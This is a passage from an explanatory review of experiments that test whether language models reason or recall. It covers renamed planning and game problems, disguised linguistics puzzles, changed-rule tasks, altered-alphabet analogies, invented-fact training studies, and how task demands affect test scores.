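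GPT-4 found a valid plan for about a third of the ordinary problems. In the renamed version, known as Mystery Blocksworld, it solved 4.3 percent when the new names were misleading words and 2 percent when they were random strings. The prompt still included every rule needed to solve the problems. Results like these helped persuade many researchers that language models could not plan.

That conclusion is now out of date, mainly because of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems from eight domains, including Blocksworld, operating an elevator, and making sandwiches for children with allergies. Some of the new Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks, while PlanBench's had at most five. They also created renamed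 versions, in which they replaced the name of every action, property and object with a random string.

| Model | Solved with usual names | Solved with random strings | Change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100 |

Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program that won part of a 2023 competition, solved 234 of the problems with either set of names, because such programs don't use the meanings of names. Gemini 3.1 Pro came within three problems of that score with only random strings as names.

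A small overall loss is more impressive than it looks because some of the valid plans had more than 200 steps. If random strings had added just a 1 percent risk of error at each step, a 100-step plan would have avoided these added errors only 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

A model can still recognise a renamed problem by its structure. In its visible reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly identified four of the eight domains despite the random strings, including Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. It never identified the other four. If recognition had kept its score high, renaming should have lowered the score much more in the domains it didn't recognise. But the number of problems it solved fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others.

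Recognising a familiar problem under new names isn't obviously cheating. A person who realises that rules written in meaningless strings describe Sokoban has understood something about how those rules fit together. They may then remember useful strategies, but they still have to solve the particular puzzle.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote considerably more reasoning when the familiar names were missing, and it sometimes reached the limit of 65,536 tokens. It may therefore have failed some of the problems because it ran out of tokens.

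On PlanBench itself, the best results leave little room for improvement. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, unaided, solved an average of 97 percent of the problems in four PlanBench collections, including Mystery Blocksworld and a logistics task with misleading names. The standard deviation across the four scores was only one point, so the score on Mystery Blocksworld can't have been much lower than the average. These collections are not easy for every recent model, since GPT-5.4 did much worse unaided than with the system of cooperating agents that the paper proposes.

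Older models still show the effect clearly. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, replacing more of the names with meaningless ones each time.

| Names replaced (%) | Problems solved (of 40) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 27 |
| 25 | 25 |
| 50 | 19 |
| 75 | 15 |
| 100 | 16 |

The problems and their shortest solutions were identical throughout, so the decline must come from the names. Qwen attempted every problem, but it increasingly wrote actions that were badly formed or broke the rules. With only 40 problems, a difference of one or two between neighbouring rows means little, but the overall decline looks gradual. We would expect a gradual decline if each familiar name helped the model a little, but not if the model had been reciting whole solutions that a few changed words would disrupt.

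### Which new names do the most harm?

The choice of new names affects how well a model scores on a renamed problem. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, tested models on 35 games whose rules they supplied in a formal logical language. The models had to work out the exact state of a game after five moves. They replaced the original names with numbered placeholders (term1, term2 and so on), unrelated dictionary words such as "chair" and "forest", or random strings of five to eight characters. The table shows how often, in percent, each model got the whole state right.

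| Model | Original names | Random strings | Placeholders | Dictionary words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4 | 64.3 | 58.3 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 | 41.1 | 42.7 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.9 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3 | 5.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Dictionary words lowered every model's score the most. Świechowski and colleagues suggest that the words' ordinary meanings conflict with their roles in the game. Placeholders have no such meanings, but they look alike, and a model may confuse term17 with term71. Random strings avoid both problems, and Świechowski and colleagues conclude that they lower scores the least. This held for all four models on a more lenient score, which gives credit for a partly correct state. On the strict score in the table, it held only for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama, while the other two did very slightly better with placeholders.

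A model that used only the rules would treat a dictionary word such as "chair" and a random string alike, since both are arbitrary labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores with the two kinds of label differed by 12 points, which is a rough measure of how much the meaning of an irrelevant word interferes. The gap between the original names and the random strings is harder to interpret, because it combines the loss of helpful meanings with the difficulty of tracking unfamiliar strings.

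Świechowski and colleagues describe the overall damage from renaming as mild, which is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro but not for GPT-OSS 120B, which kept at most about a fifth of its original score. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro lost more on longer tasks, with placeholders lowering its score by about 9 points after one move and 18 points after ten. Small errors in keeping track of names would add up like this even if the model understood each rule equally well under any name.

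(In the older PlanBench results, GPT-4 did slightly worse with random strings than with misleading words. Both scores were so close to zero that they say little about which kind of name is harder.)

### Languages in disguise

Blocks are easy to rename because nothing depends on their names. Renaming the words of a natural language takes more care because their letters can follow rules. In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this with 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. A typical problem gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the student has to work out enough of the grammar to translate new ones.

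One problem concerns a Turkish suffix that means "without". It takes the form *-siz* after the vowels *e* and *i*, *-suz* after *o* and *u*, *-süz* after *ö* and *ü*, and *-sız* after *a* and *ı*. Shuffling the vowels at random would destroy this pattern and make the problem much harder, but exchanging whole pairs preserves it. For example, swapping *e* and *i* with *o* and *u* turns *evsiz* ("homeless") into *ovsuz*, which is no longer Turkish but still follows the rule. Linguistics experts wrote a separate set of permitted exchanges for each problem, and Khouja and colleagues produced up to six disguised versions of each problem.

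The best score fell from about 59 percent on the original problems to 48 percent, achieved by GPT-5, on the disguised ones. People's scores also fell, by about 6 percent on a small sample of easier problems. A later section discusses this kind of comparison.

The models probably did worse partly because they could no longer use what they had already learned about the languages. When Khouja and colleagues removed the information needed to solve the problems, GPT-4o still got 8 percent of the original questions right, compared with 2 percent of the disguised ones. Some of its correct answers were straightforward translations. For example, it could translate "A doctor went to Wales" because it had already learned Welsh. Scores also fell by nearly 60 points on the problems about Japanese, Finnish and Italian, languages with plenty of text for a model to learn from.

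Memorised answers can't explain the whole effect. Khouja and colleagues also tested five new problems from the 2025 competition before anyone had put them online, and disguising the language lowered scores by a comparable amount.

The 11-point gap seems mostly to measure how much the models already knew about the languages. It isn't the share of right answers that involved no reasoning, since a model may know some Finnish and also be able to work out an unfamiliar grammar. The 48 percent score on the disguised problems is the better guide to that second ability, and it leaves a lot of room for improvement. GPT-5 got 81 percent at the easiest level but less than 31 percent at the hardest.

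Disguised words could also be harder just because the model breaks them into strange tokens. Khouja and colleagues checked this by feeding the words to Aya-23-35B, an older multilingual model, one character at a time. Its score on the disguised problems fell from 5.0 to 3.5 percent, so the usual tokenization was evidently not holding it back. But this is weak evidence about GPT-5, because Aya-23-35B got so few answers right.

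### Rewriting that adds work

Some experiments rewrite the whole problem, not just its names, in a form meant to preserve its meaning. In *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*, Borah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested models on logic, family relationships, number series and directions. GPT-5 got 98 percent of the logic questions right in their original form and 56 percent after rewriting. Asking it to reason step by step raised its score on the rewritten questions only to 61 percent. Borah and colleagues conclude that current models rely heavily on surface patterns instead of genuine understanding.

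The rewriting changed more than the words, so this result may not be the sharp reversal of the planning results that it appears to be. In one example, the original walk is 5 km north and 3 km east. The rewritten version goes 6 km north, 4 km east, 6 km south, 3 km east, 4 km west and 5 km north. The walker ends up in the same place, but the solver has to add up six movements instead of two. Even a model that understands directions well would have three times as many chances to make a mistake.

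Some of the rewritten statements aren't equivalent to the originals. "A is the brother of B" becomes "A is the sister-in-law's husband of B", but your sister-in-law could be your wife's sister, whose husband isn't your brother. Another example turns "Humans are mammals" into a long sentence beginning "It is false that if there exists an entity that is not an animal". Read literally, the new sentence also means that something exists that isn't an animal. Two human annotators approved the rewritten questions, and people who tried them reportedly got up to 99 percent right. Perhaps they understood the intended meaning, but a model that took the sentences literally could lose marks.

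Renaming preserves the structure of a problem only when that structure is stated somewhere other than in the names. A block can be renamed without changing the problem because the rules specify everything that matters about it. Borah and colleagues replaced the numbers in the number series with the names of planets, sums of character codes, or long cryptographic strings. Replacing 2, 4, 6, 8 with Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn removes the relation between the terms unless the solver knows or can recover the code.

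Borah and colleagues also applied a test meant to detect whether a model has seen a text during training. Llama 3.1 8B's scores on this test were higher for the rewritten questions, which they interpret as greater reliance on memorisation. But they had only just written those questions, so Llama can hardly have memorised them, and the higher scores probably reflect something else about the wording.

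GPT-5's fall from 98 to 56 percent still shows a real weakness, which matters to anyone who relies on a model to read a contract full of double negatives. Measuring how much of the fall comes from the wording would require a third version of each question, with as many steps as the rewritten version but in plain language. For example, a six-part walk with no detours would show how much accuracy GPT-5 loses from the extra arithmetic alone.

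### Changing the rules

Li and colleagues' sentences about vegetarian cats changed one fact and asked what followed. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, extended the idea to whole tasks. They describe a task as a function of an input and a "world", meaning the set of conditions under which someone carries it out. The usual test keeps the world fixed and varies the input:

answer = *f*(input, world)

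Wu and colleagues instead kept the kind of input and the general procedure, and changed the world. They did this for 11 tasks, including these:

- *Addition* in base 8, 9, 11 or 16 instead of base 10.
- *Programming* in "ThonPy", which is identical to Python except that it counts the items of a list from 1 instead of 0.
- *Logic* with premises rewritten to contradict common sense.
- *Directions* on a map whose axes are swapped or rotated.
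- *Chords* on a guitar or ukulele with one or two strings tuned differently.
- *Chess* with the knights and bishops in each other's starting places.

In the chess task, the model must judge whether a series of four opening moves is legal. In ordinary chess, a knight can start the game by moving to c3. If the knights and bishops swap starting positions, no knight can reach c3 on the first move, although one of them can reach b3 or d3. A model that has only learned which openings people play will still call the move to c3 legal, while a model that works out where a knight can go from its new position will call it illegal.

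Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2, which are all early models now. Each task included a simpler question to check that the model had understood the changed rule. On most tasks the models did better than chance under the changed rules, but consistently and substantially worse than under the usual ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some abstract ability but often relied on narrow procedures that worked only under the usual rules.

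If GPT-4 had only been reciting, its answers under the changed rules should have been no better than guesses. But someone who fully understood carrying would need only a little more care in base 9. The results suggest a mixture, such as a general method for adding columns combined with many memorized sums.

Wu and colleagues' comparison can show how much worse a model does when conditions are unusual, provided that the task is about equally hard. A good score would not have proved that a model could handle an entirely new rule, because the conditions weren't entirely new, and Wu and colleagues didn't claim they were. Plenty of people have written about base 9, and some programming languages count from 1. The method is still sound, but the 2023 scores are not a guide to current models, the best of which can presumably add in base 9 easily.

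The game-playing experiment included a changed-rule test by accident, because the description of one game, *farmers*, was faulty. Common sense suggests that a player who buys or grows one kind of goods should lose any other kind they were holding, but the written rules left this out. The two Gemini models worked out the later states of the game as if the missing rules were there. When Świechowski and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the description contained mistakes, it identified the omission.

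The test scored Gemini's answer as wrong because the task was to follow the rules as written. But the error came from a sensible idea of how the game should work, which would be useful for proofreading the rules. Changed-rule tests will sometimes penalise a model for applying structured knowledge too readily, rather than for lacking it.

### The dispute over reordered alphabets

A letter-string analogy shows one string changing, such as *a b c d* to *a b c e*, and asks for the same change to another, such as *i j k l*. Most people answer *i j k m*. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 scored higher than the average of 57 university students on most types of these problems. They concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in GPT-3 without specific training.

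Critics suspected that GPT-3 was relying on its familiarity with the alphabet. If the prompt sets out a new alphabet in which *m* and *t* have swapped places, *t* comes after *l*. The right answer to the question above then becomes *i j k t*, and *i j k m* becomes a detectable error. Damian Hodel and Jevin West soon reported that GPT-3 failed on simple problems with altered alphabets.

In a later, larger test, reported in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet out of place, or replaced the alphabet with a sequence of symbols. They gave the problems to GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and over 250 people. On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models' accuracy dropped sharply when the alphabet was changed, especially with symbols. Averaged over all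 the alphabets, people got 75 percent of these problems right and GPT-4 got 45 percent.

The contrast was smaller on harder problems, which could also involve reversing the letters or putting an *x* between them. With three such complications, people were right only 26 percent of the time and GPT-4 20 percent, so changing the alphabet could not lower either score much.

Webb and colleagues replied that the problems with altered alphabets also tested counting. A model has to count positions in a list to use an unfamiliar alphabet, and language models of that period were known to be bad at counting. They reported that when GPT-4 could write and run a short program to find the positions, it solved the altered problems about as well as people did.

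This is a reasonable defence, and the result with the program is good evidence for it. A model that writes code to find the next letter in the stated alphabet, and applies it to the right part of the string, must have identified what the analogy requires. But Lewis and Mitchell had found that the models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in each new alphabet, and the simplest analogies need little more than that. The models may have lacked a way to do several of these steps in a row without writing anything down. Lewis and Mitchell cut off each response as soon as the answer was complete, and they did not test prompts that asked for written reasoning or models trained for it.

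One could test the counting explanation more directly by printing each letter's position next to it in the prompt. If the models then did as well as people, counting was the obstacle. If they still answered *i j k m*, the old alphabet was interfering.

Lewis and Mitchell's other experiment is harder to explain by counting. It used three-by-three grids in which numbers follow a pattern and the solver fills in a blank. They moved the blank from its usual place at the bottom right in one variant and replaced the digits with symbols in another. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

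| | Original | Blank moved | Digits replaced with symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 48.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 47.7 | 79.2 |

Renaming barely changed any scores, so the models weren't relying on familiar digits. Moving the blank lowered the models' scores by more than 30 points, even though the numbers and rules stayed the same and GPT-4 had no trouble identifying where the blank was. The scores probably fell because a model can fill a blank at the end by continuing the text, which is what next-token training rewards, while a blank in the middle also requires it to use what comes after. If so, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had learned the patterns in a form they could use in only one direction.

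Giving the same grids to a current reasoning model would be interesting, because such a model can restate the puzzle in a more convenient order before it answers.

Later work has moved away from alphabets. Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, paired ordinary words with strings of characters according to a rule that the solver had to discover. For example, *square* goes with C C C, *rectangle* with c c c, and *circle* with C C, so *oval* should go with c c. In harder problems, the symbols depend on facts about what the word refers to. A horse might be four asterisks because it is a mammal with four legs, while an ant is six exclamation marks because it has six legs and is not a mammal. The model can learn about horses and ants in training, but it has to infer from the prompt which of their properties matter.

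The best model matched people in every version of the task that depended on such properties, and did better than people when it had to combine two of them. On the shape problems, the best models also reached human level, but they were more sensitive than people to the order of the examples. Adding an irrelevant line, such as a pillow paired with A P, also hurt their performance. Musker and colleagues think that models like these could show how analogy might arise from general learning, but probably don't solve the problems the way people do.

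## Can the training text be controlled instead of the prompt?

Renaming a problem or changing its rules alters only the prompt. The model still has everything it learned in training, and outsiders usually can't check what the training text included. Some researchers therefore write part or all of that text themselves. They know every regularity in what they wrote and can leave a fact out on purpose, so a model that predicts the missing fact can't have copied it.

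But leaving the fact out isn't enough. Suppose the text says that blenks and drusps both burrow, hum and shed their fur, and that blenks eat moss, but never says what drusps eat. A model might complete "drusps eat" with "moss" either because similar animals tend to eat similar things or because moss is the only food in the text. To tell these explanations apart, the text also needs other foods that appear as often as moss but are eaten by animals less similar to drusps.

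### From scratch or on top of ordinary text

A model trained from scratch starts with random weights and learns only from the text the experimenter provides. This gives the experimenter complete control, but it leaves the model without English or any exposure to things that come in kinds. If the model fails, it may simply have had too little information to learn from.

The alternative is continued training, which takes a model already trained on ordinary text and trains it further on text that includes the invented facts. Fine-tuning is continued training on a small, specialised collection, usually without the ordinary text. The model keeps its grammar and whatever it has learned about how categories work, so success shows that it can learn new categories from text, but not that it learned what a category is from those particular sentences.

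### Eight invented things

In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) used continued training on text about eight invented things with names like "bisder" and "ruper". They arranged the things in a tree, with two halves of four and two pairs in each half. All eight share two properties, the members of each half share two more, and the members of each pair share another two. The training text states only which thing has which property, in sentences like "Research confirms that bisder gruffles deakly", and never mentions the halves or pairs.

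Bisder also has a property that its partner, ruper, lacks in the text: it "chubbles bragely". Each of the six things outside this pair has a property of its own too. Sobotka and colleagues then tracked three probabilities during training:

| Measure | Example | What the text contains |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | "bragely" after "bisder chubbles" | This fact |
| Generalisation within a category | "bragely" after "ruper chubbles" | The same fact about ruper's partner |
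| Generalisation across categories | "rourly" after "ruper chubbles" | The same fact about something outside the pair |

The difference between the last two rows, which they call the induction advantage, shows whether the model extends a property further to a close relative than to a distant one:

advantage = log P(bragely | ruper chubbles) − average log P(other things' adverbs | ruper chubbles)

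They averaged this over 12 sentence patterns, 10 of which never appeared in training. An advantage of 1 means the model gives the partner's adverb about 2.7 times the typical probability of the other adverbs.

Both completions follow the same verb because comparing whole properties with different verbs proved unreliable. This was partly because some invented names resembled real words, which made the model's next prediction erratic. With the verb supplied, the model only has to predict the adverb, and any of the candidates could plausibly follow. The adverbs also have the same number of tokens, so none benefits from being shorter. Neither "bragely" nor "rourly" ever occurred with "ruper", so simple co-occurrence can't favour either.

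The main experiments used Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B, two small open models with published training data and intermediate versions. This allowed Sobotka and colleagues to resume the original training partway through and mix in the invented facts, which made up roughly 2 to 4 percent of the tokens. In both models, recall was highest, and generalisation within a category was well above generalisation across categories. When they removed the shared properties from the text, generalisation was the same within and across categories. How far the models generalised a new property must therefore have depended on the shared properties.

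This rules out a stored sentence and a direct association between two words. It doesn't rule out the kind of profile that the skunk and raccoon table used in the first section. Ruper has six properties in the text and every other thing has seven, so the cosines are easy to work out:

| Compared with ruper | Shared properties | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Its partner | 6 | 0.93 |
| The other pair in its half | 4 | 0.62 |
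| The other half | 2 | 0.31 |

A program that copied properties from the thing with the most similar profile would pass the test without representing a tree. Sobotka and colleagues also recovered the tree by clustering the models' internal vectors, exactly for OLMo and almost exactly for Pythia. But the tree is already implicit in these cosines, so clustering them could recover it too. The test can't separate categories from similarity because none of the eight invented things resembles one category while belonging to another, as Keil's raccoon does after its operation.

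Sobotka and colleagues stopped adding the invented facts after 5,000 training steps and continued training on ordinary text alone. Within a few hundred steps, the models' recall of the facts and their correct pattern of generalisation had both decayed. People, by contrast, often remember how a subject is organised after forgetting the details. The decay doesn't mean that a model's knowledge of real animals is equally fragile, since ordinary text keeps mentioning them.

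Models already trained on more ordinary text generally showed a larger advantage. The advantage was smaller in larger models, falling from Pythia's 70-million-parameter version to its 2.8-billion-parameter version and from OLMo 2 1B to 7B. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models store each fact so quickly that they have less need to group the things, and larger Pythia models did memorise the facts faster. However, each model kept the learning rate (which governs the size of each adjustment to the weights) from its original training, so size wasn't the only difference. All the models were also trained on the same amount of invented text, and the larger ones might need more of it to generalise.

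### Learning the examples but not the rule

A child who learns that balls are round and blocks are square may also learn that shape usually determines an object's name. Psychologists call such a generalisation about generalisations an overhypothesis. With it, the child needs only one example of a new kind of object to know what shape to expect of the next one, though not what colour.

Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, trained small models from scratch, with 3.4 to 25.6 million parameters, on text describing 32 kinds of object. Each kind always has the same shape, while its colour and texture vary. In the sentence "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", for example, "mundi" is the shape of every blicket. Given a familiar noun and a choice of two shapes, the models always preferred the right one. For new nouns they were right only 51 to 52 percent of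 the time, which is close to chance. Cacioli concludes that next-token training on text like this produces memory for examples but not the higher-order rule that objects with the same name share a shape.

The scores on new nouns are much weaker evidence than they look. The models had to choose between two shapes for a noun they had never seen, which is like asking a child whether a dax is round or square before showing the child a dax. A child who knew that shape defines each kind would still have to guess. Cacioli used a statistical model of an ideal learner to check that the text contained the rule, but even an ideal learner couldn't have passed this test.

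A follow-up test was fairer because it first gave the models an example, "A zull is a sallo lavo glaven thing". This improved the average rank of the correct shape for a zull from 5.65 to 4.28. But the same example helped almost as much (4.33) when the question was about a different new noun, so the models were apparently just repeating a recent shape word.

This test has a problem too, because training had never adjusted the models' internal vectors for the new nouns. The models processed these nouns so similarly (a cosine of about 0.999) that they could barely distinguish them. When Cacioli substituted the vectors of familiar nouns, the models distinguished the new nouns normally. Repeating the test with those vectors would help show whether the models lacked the rule or just lacked usable vectors for the new nouns.

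The clearest evidence against the models having a theory comes from a version of the text in which texture, not shape, defines some of the kinds. On those kinds, the models got 98 to 100 percent right when the question used the usual sentence pattern, but only 14 to 24 percent when it gave just the noun. They seem to have learned which sort of word goes where in a sentence, or defaulted to shape words, instead of learning which feature matters for which noun. Cacioli acknowledges that the text's repetitive sentences may encourage this shortcut.

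The study doesn't contradict *Latent Taxonomies*, which tested models that already knew English. Ruper had six known properties from which those models could infer a seventh, but there was no earlier information about Cacioli's new nouns.

### The same facts in training or in the prompt

A model can get facts from its training or from its prompt, and it may generalise differently in each case. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They took a hierarchy of 110 real categories of animals and objects and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words, so that dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". They then wrote 2,200 short documents about the renamed hierarchy. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, on these documents or put documents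 from the set in its prompt.

The questions came in four types, roughly in order of difficulty:

- *Rephrasings* of a stated fact.
- *Reversals*, such as inferring that abmes include gruds from the statement that gruds are a type of abme.
- *Syllogisms*, such as inferring that gruds are rony because gruds are abmes and abmes are rony.
- *Held-out categories*, where the documents state only which larger category something belongs to, and the model has to infer the rest.

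The wrong options were properties that the documents gave to other categories, so a model couldn't succeed just by recognising a familiar property. Learning from the prompt worked better overall, especially for reversals and syllogisms.

On held-out categories, though, the prompt helped very little. These questions resemble a defined-string prompt, but their answers also depend on nonsense facts scattered through a very long prompt. For their largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues included only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, so a fact that appeared in few documents could be missing from it.

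Fine-tuning did worst on an earlier test about fictional celebrities. After training on sentences that gave a name and then a description, Gemini almost never got the name right when given the description. It always chose names that had come at the end of a training sentence. With the same sentences in the prompt, it was nearly perfect. In the animal hierarchy, by contrast, fine-tuning produced some correct reversals. Lampinen and colleagues think that related facts helped, because a text that contains "birds include eagles" may also mention that eagles have wings, which gives the model another way to connect eagles to birds.

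These results make a failure after fine-tuning hard to interpret. Gemini evidently could reverse a relation, but fine-tuning had stored the fact in a form that didn't support reversal. Lampinen and colleagues had a model write out what followed from the documents and added those inferences to the training text. This improved fine-tuning, which then often worked better than putting the documents in the prompt. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) later found that such added text didn't help with a new body of knowledge. Training a model to reason in writing did help with reversals like those about the celebrities, but putting the facts in the prompt still worked best.

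Putting the facts in the prompt isn't an entirely fair comparison either. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense considerably lowered Gemini's score when the facts were in the prompt. A smaller version of Gemini also did worse with the facts in the prompt than with fine-tuning on some types of question, including syllogisms.

### Does memorisation come first?

Small models trained on artificial grammars appear to learn broad word classes before narrower ones. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, trained 100 tiny models on strings whose words belong to nested classes. One class, Q, contains 40 words in four groups of ten, and the earlier words in a string determine which group may come next. The models first learned that some Q word was due, then narrowed it down to two groups, and finally to one.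 This order suggests that they did not begin by memorising sentences and only later find the pattern behind them, so an experimenter may have no such switch to look for.

Partway through training, one of the models ranked all 40 Q words above every other word but mixed up the four groups. It therefore gave some forbidden words a higher probability than words that had appeared in that position in its training text. A model that had started by storing individual strings would not make this mistake.

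In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026), the same three researchers found a way to measure the two processes separately. Their second grammar has 60 words in six classes of ten, and every string has six words. They measured each string's surprisal in bits, as in the experiments on talking peanuts. Three reference points help to interpret the results:

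- A model that knows nothing needs 6 × log₂ 60, or 35.4 bits per string.
- A model that knows the grammar perfectly, but not which strings were in its training text, needs 1 + 6 × log₂ 10, or 20.9 bits. (The extra bit is for a choice between two word orders.)
- A model that also remembers exactly which strings it saw needs log₂ 1,000,000, or 19.9 bits, because the training text contains one million of the two million grammatical strings.

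Early in training, the number of bits fell together for strings the models had seen and strings they hadn't. The smallest of the three models then stayed close to 20.9 bits for both. In the two larger models, the seen strings eventually fell below that level and the unseen strings rose above it. The largest model eventually gave almost every seen string a higher probability than the unseen ones, so memorisation had damaged what it had learned earlier. But by the end, these models had gone through the training text about 128 times, far more often than developers usually repeat most of a large model's text.

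The results are less clear-cut for models trained on ordinary text. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied passages that fully trained Pythia models can recite. By step 10,000 of about 143,000, the one-billion-parameter Pythia correctly predicted more than 80 percent of the tokens in these passages, almost twice as many as in comparison passages. Its score on BLiMP, the grammar benchmark, was only then reaching its first plateau. Eichin and colleagues conclude that much memorisation happens during or even before basic grammatical learning. But they chose these passages because the models ended up memorising them, so the result shows that memorisation can start early, not that it dominates early training.

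*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports that models memorise until they run out of capacity, which it estimates at 3.6 bits per parameter, and then begin to generalise. This seems to contradict the grammar studies, but Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on text collections of increasing size, whereas Wang and colleagues followed individual models through training. A model could generalise early in training and still memorise more when it has less text to learn from.

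Memorising and generalising probably don't separate cleanly. A model of English has to learn both the rule that turns "jump" into "jumped" and the exception that turns "go" into "went", an example given in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026). *Reason to Rote* (2025) examined models that had memorised noisy training examples and found that the parts responsible for generalising appeared to be a subset of the parts responsible for memorising. It may therefore make more sense to ask how much each process contributed to an answer than which kind of model produced it. The 20.9-bit line measures this for an artificial grammar, but nobody can calculate an equivalent for English.

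### Small models and artificial text

Complete control over the text makes these experiments less realistic. The things people know about don't form a tidy tree of eight, and most of the models in these studies are tiny compared with the systems people use. Sobotka and colleagues expect a larger or messier taxonomy to weaken their effect without reversing it, but they haven't tested this. They also put their invented facts in every batch of training text, because models that saw the facts less often failed to learn even the stated ones. The effect shrank as the models grew, so we can't assume it would appear in a much larger one.

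Another option is to remove part of a real text. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, did this with Wikipedia and a 67-million-parameter model. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they estimated which sentences had most influenced the model's preferences, set aside those that contained the pattern, and retrained the model from scratch without the 60,000 most influential of the rest. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 points more than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Removing the sentences whose vocabulary best matched the test did less damage, so shared words don't explain the effect.

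Models don't always learn from such indirect evidence. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes a 2024 study that added sentences with invented words to the training text. The models learned a pattern when the added sentences showed the new word in it, but not when the evidence was indirect.

Experimenters can use larger models if they withhold everything written after a certain date. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a 7.24-billion-parameter model on text from before 1913. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931. If no later text slipped through, neither model's training text can include Keil's raccoon, Berko's wugs or the improvised mop, so an experimenter could use the original stories without renaming anything. But the experimenter would still be far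 from knowing every regularity in the training text, which is 54 billion tokens long in Luo and colleagues' collection.

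## Does failing a controlled test show that the theory is missing?

A model that has the theory may answer correctly at first and then do worse when an experimenter changes the words, because the change usually gives the model extra work. Unless the change removed a cue and did nothing else, the worse answers don't show that the model was relying on the original words.

Developmental psychologists have long had the same problem with children. A child may have the ability being tested and still fail because the question is confusing or there is too much to remember. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, well before they can talk, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, apply the psychologists' term "task demands" to language models.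 It refers to difficulties that are unrelated to the ability under test. Putting sums in a story adds a task demand to an arithmetic test, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder.

Bayes' rule, which the first section applied to right answers, also shows how much a wrong one should count:

odds after a failure = odds before × P(failure | theory) / P(failure | no theory)

Suppose a model without the theory would fail a renamed problem 80 percent of the time. If renaming adds no work, a model with the theory might fail 5 percent of the time, so a failure divides the odds of a theory by 16. If the strange names alone would make that model fail 60 percent of the time, a failure divides the odds by only 1.3. (These numbers are invented.)

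The controls in the previous sections can give the model at least four extra tasks: handling strings that break into many tokens, keeping track of definitions, suppressing a familiar meaning, and following an unusual instruction.

### Longer strings and more to keep track of

A model usually reads a common word as one token but splits a strange string into several, and it has to reproduce all of them whenever it uses the name. If it copies each token correctly 99.9 percent of the time, a solution that mentions one-token names 50 times will have no copying errors 95 percent of the time. With four-token names, this falls to 82 percent.

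*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tested models on invented language rules. The rules whose correct answers looked least like English also had answers that broke into the most pieces, so a low score on such a rule could reflect either the strangeness of the rule or the difficulty of writing out the answer.

Token splitting doesn't explain every failure. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models to work out what programs do under formal rules given in the prompt. One version swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that "+" meant subtraction. Another replaced the symbols with letters from the rarely seen Caucasian Albanian script, which raised the median length of the human-written programs from 81 to 142 tokens. Accuracy was as high as 90 percent under the usual rules but fell by as much as 40 to 60 points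 with changed rules and more complex programs. Swapping meanings left the median length at 81 tokens, so token splitting can't explain the losses in that version.

An experimenter can also reduce the problem in advance. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) describes number puzzles written with a space between every character, or between every meaningful part of a word, so that a model can't misread where each part begins and ends.

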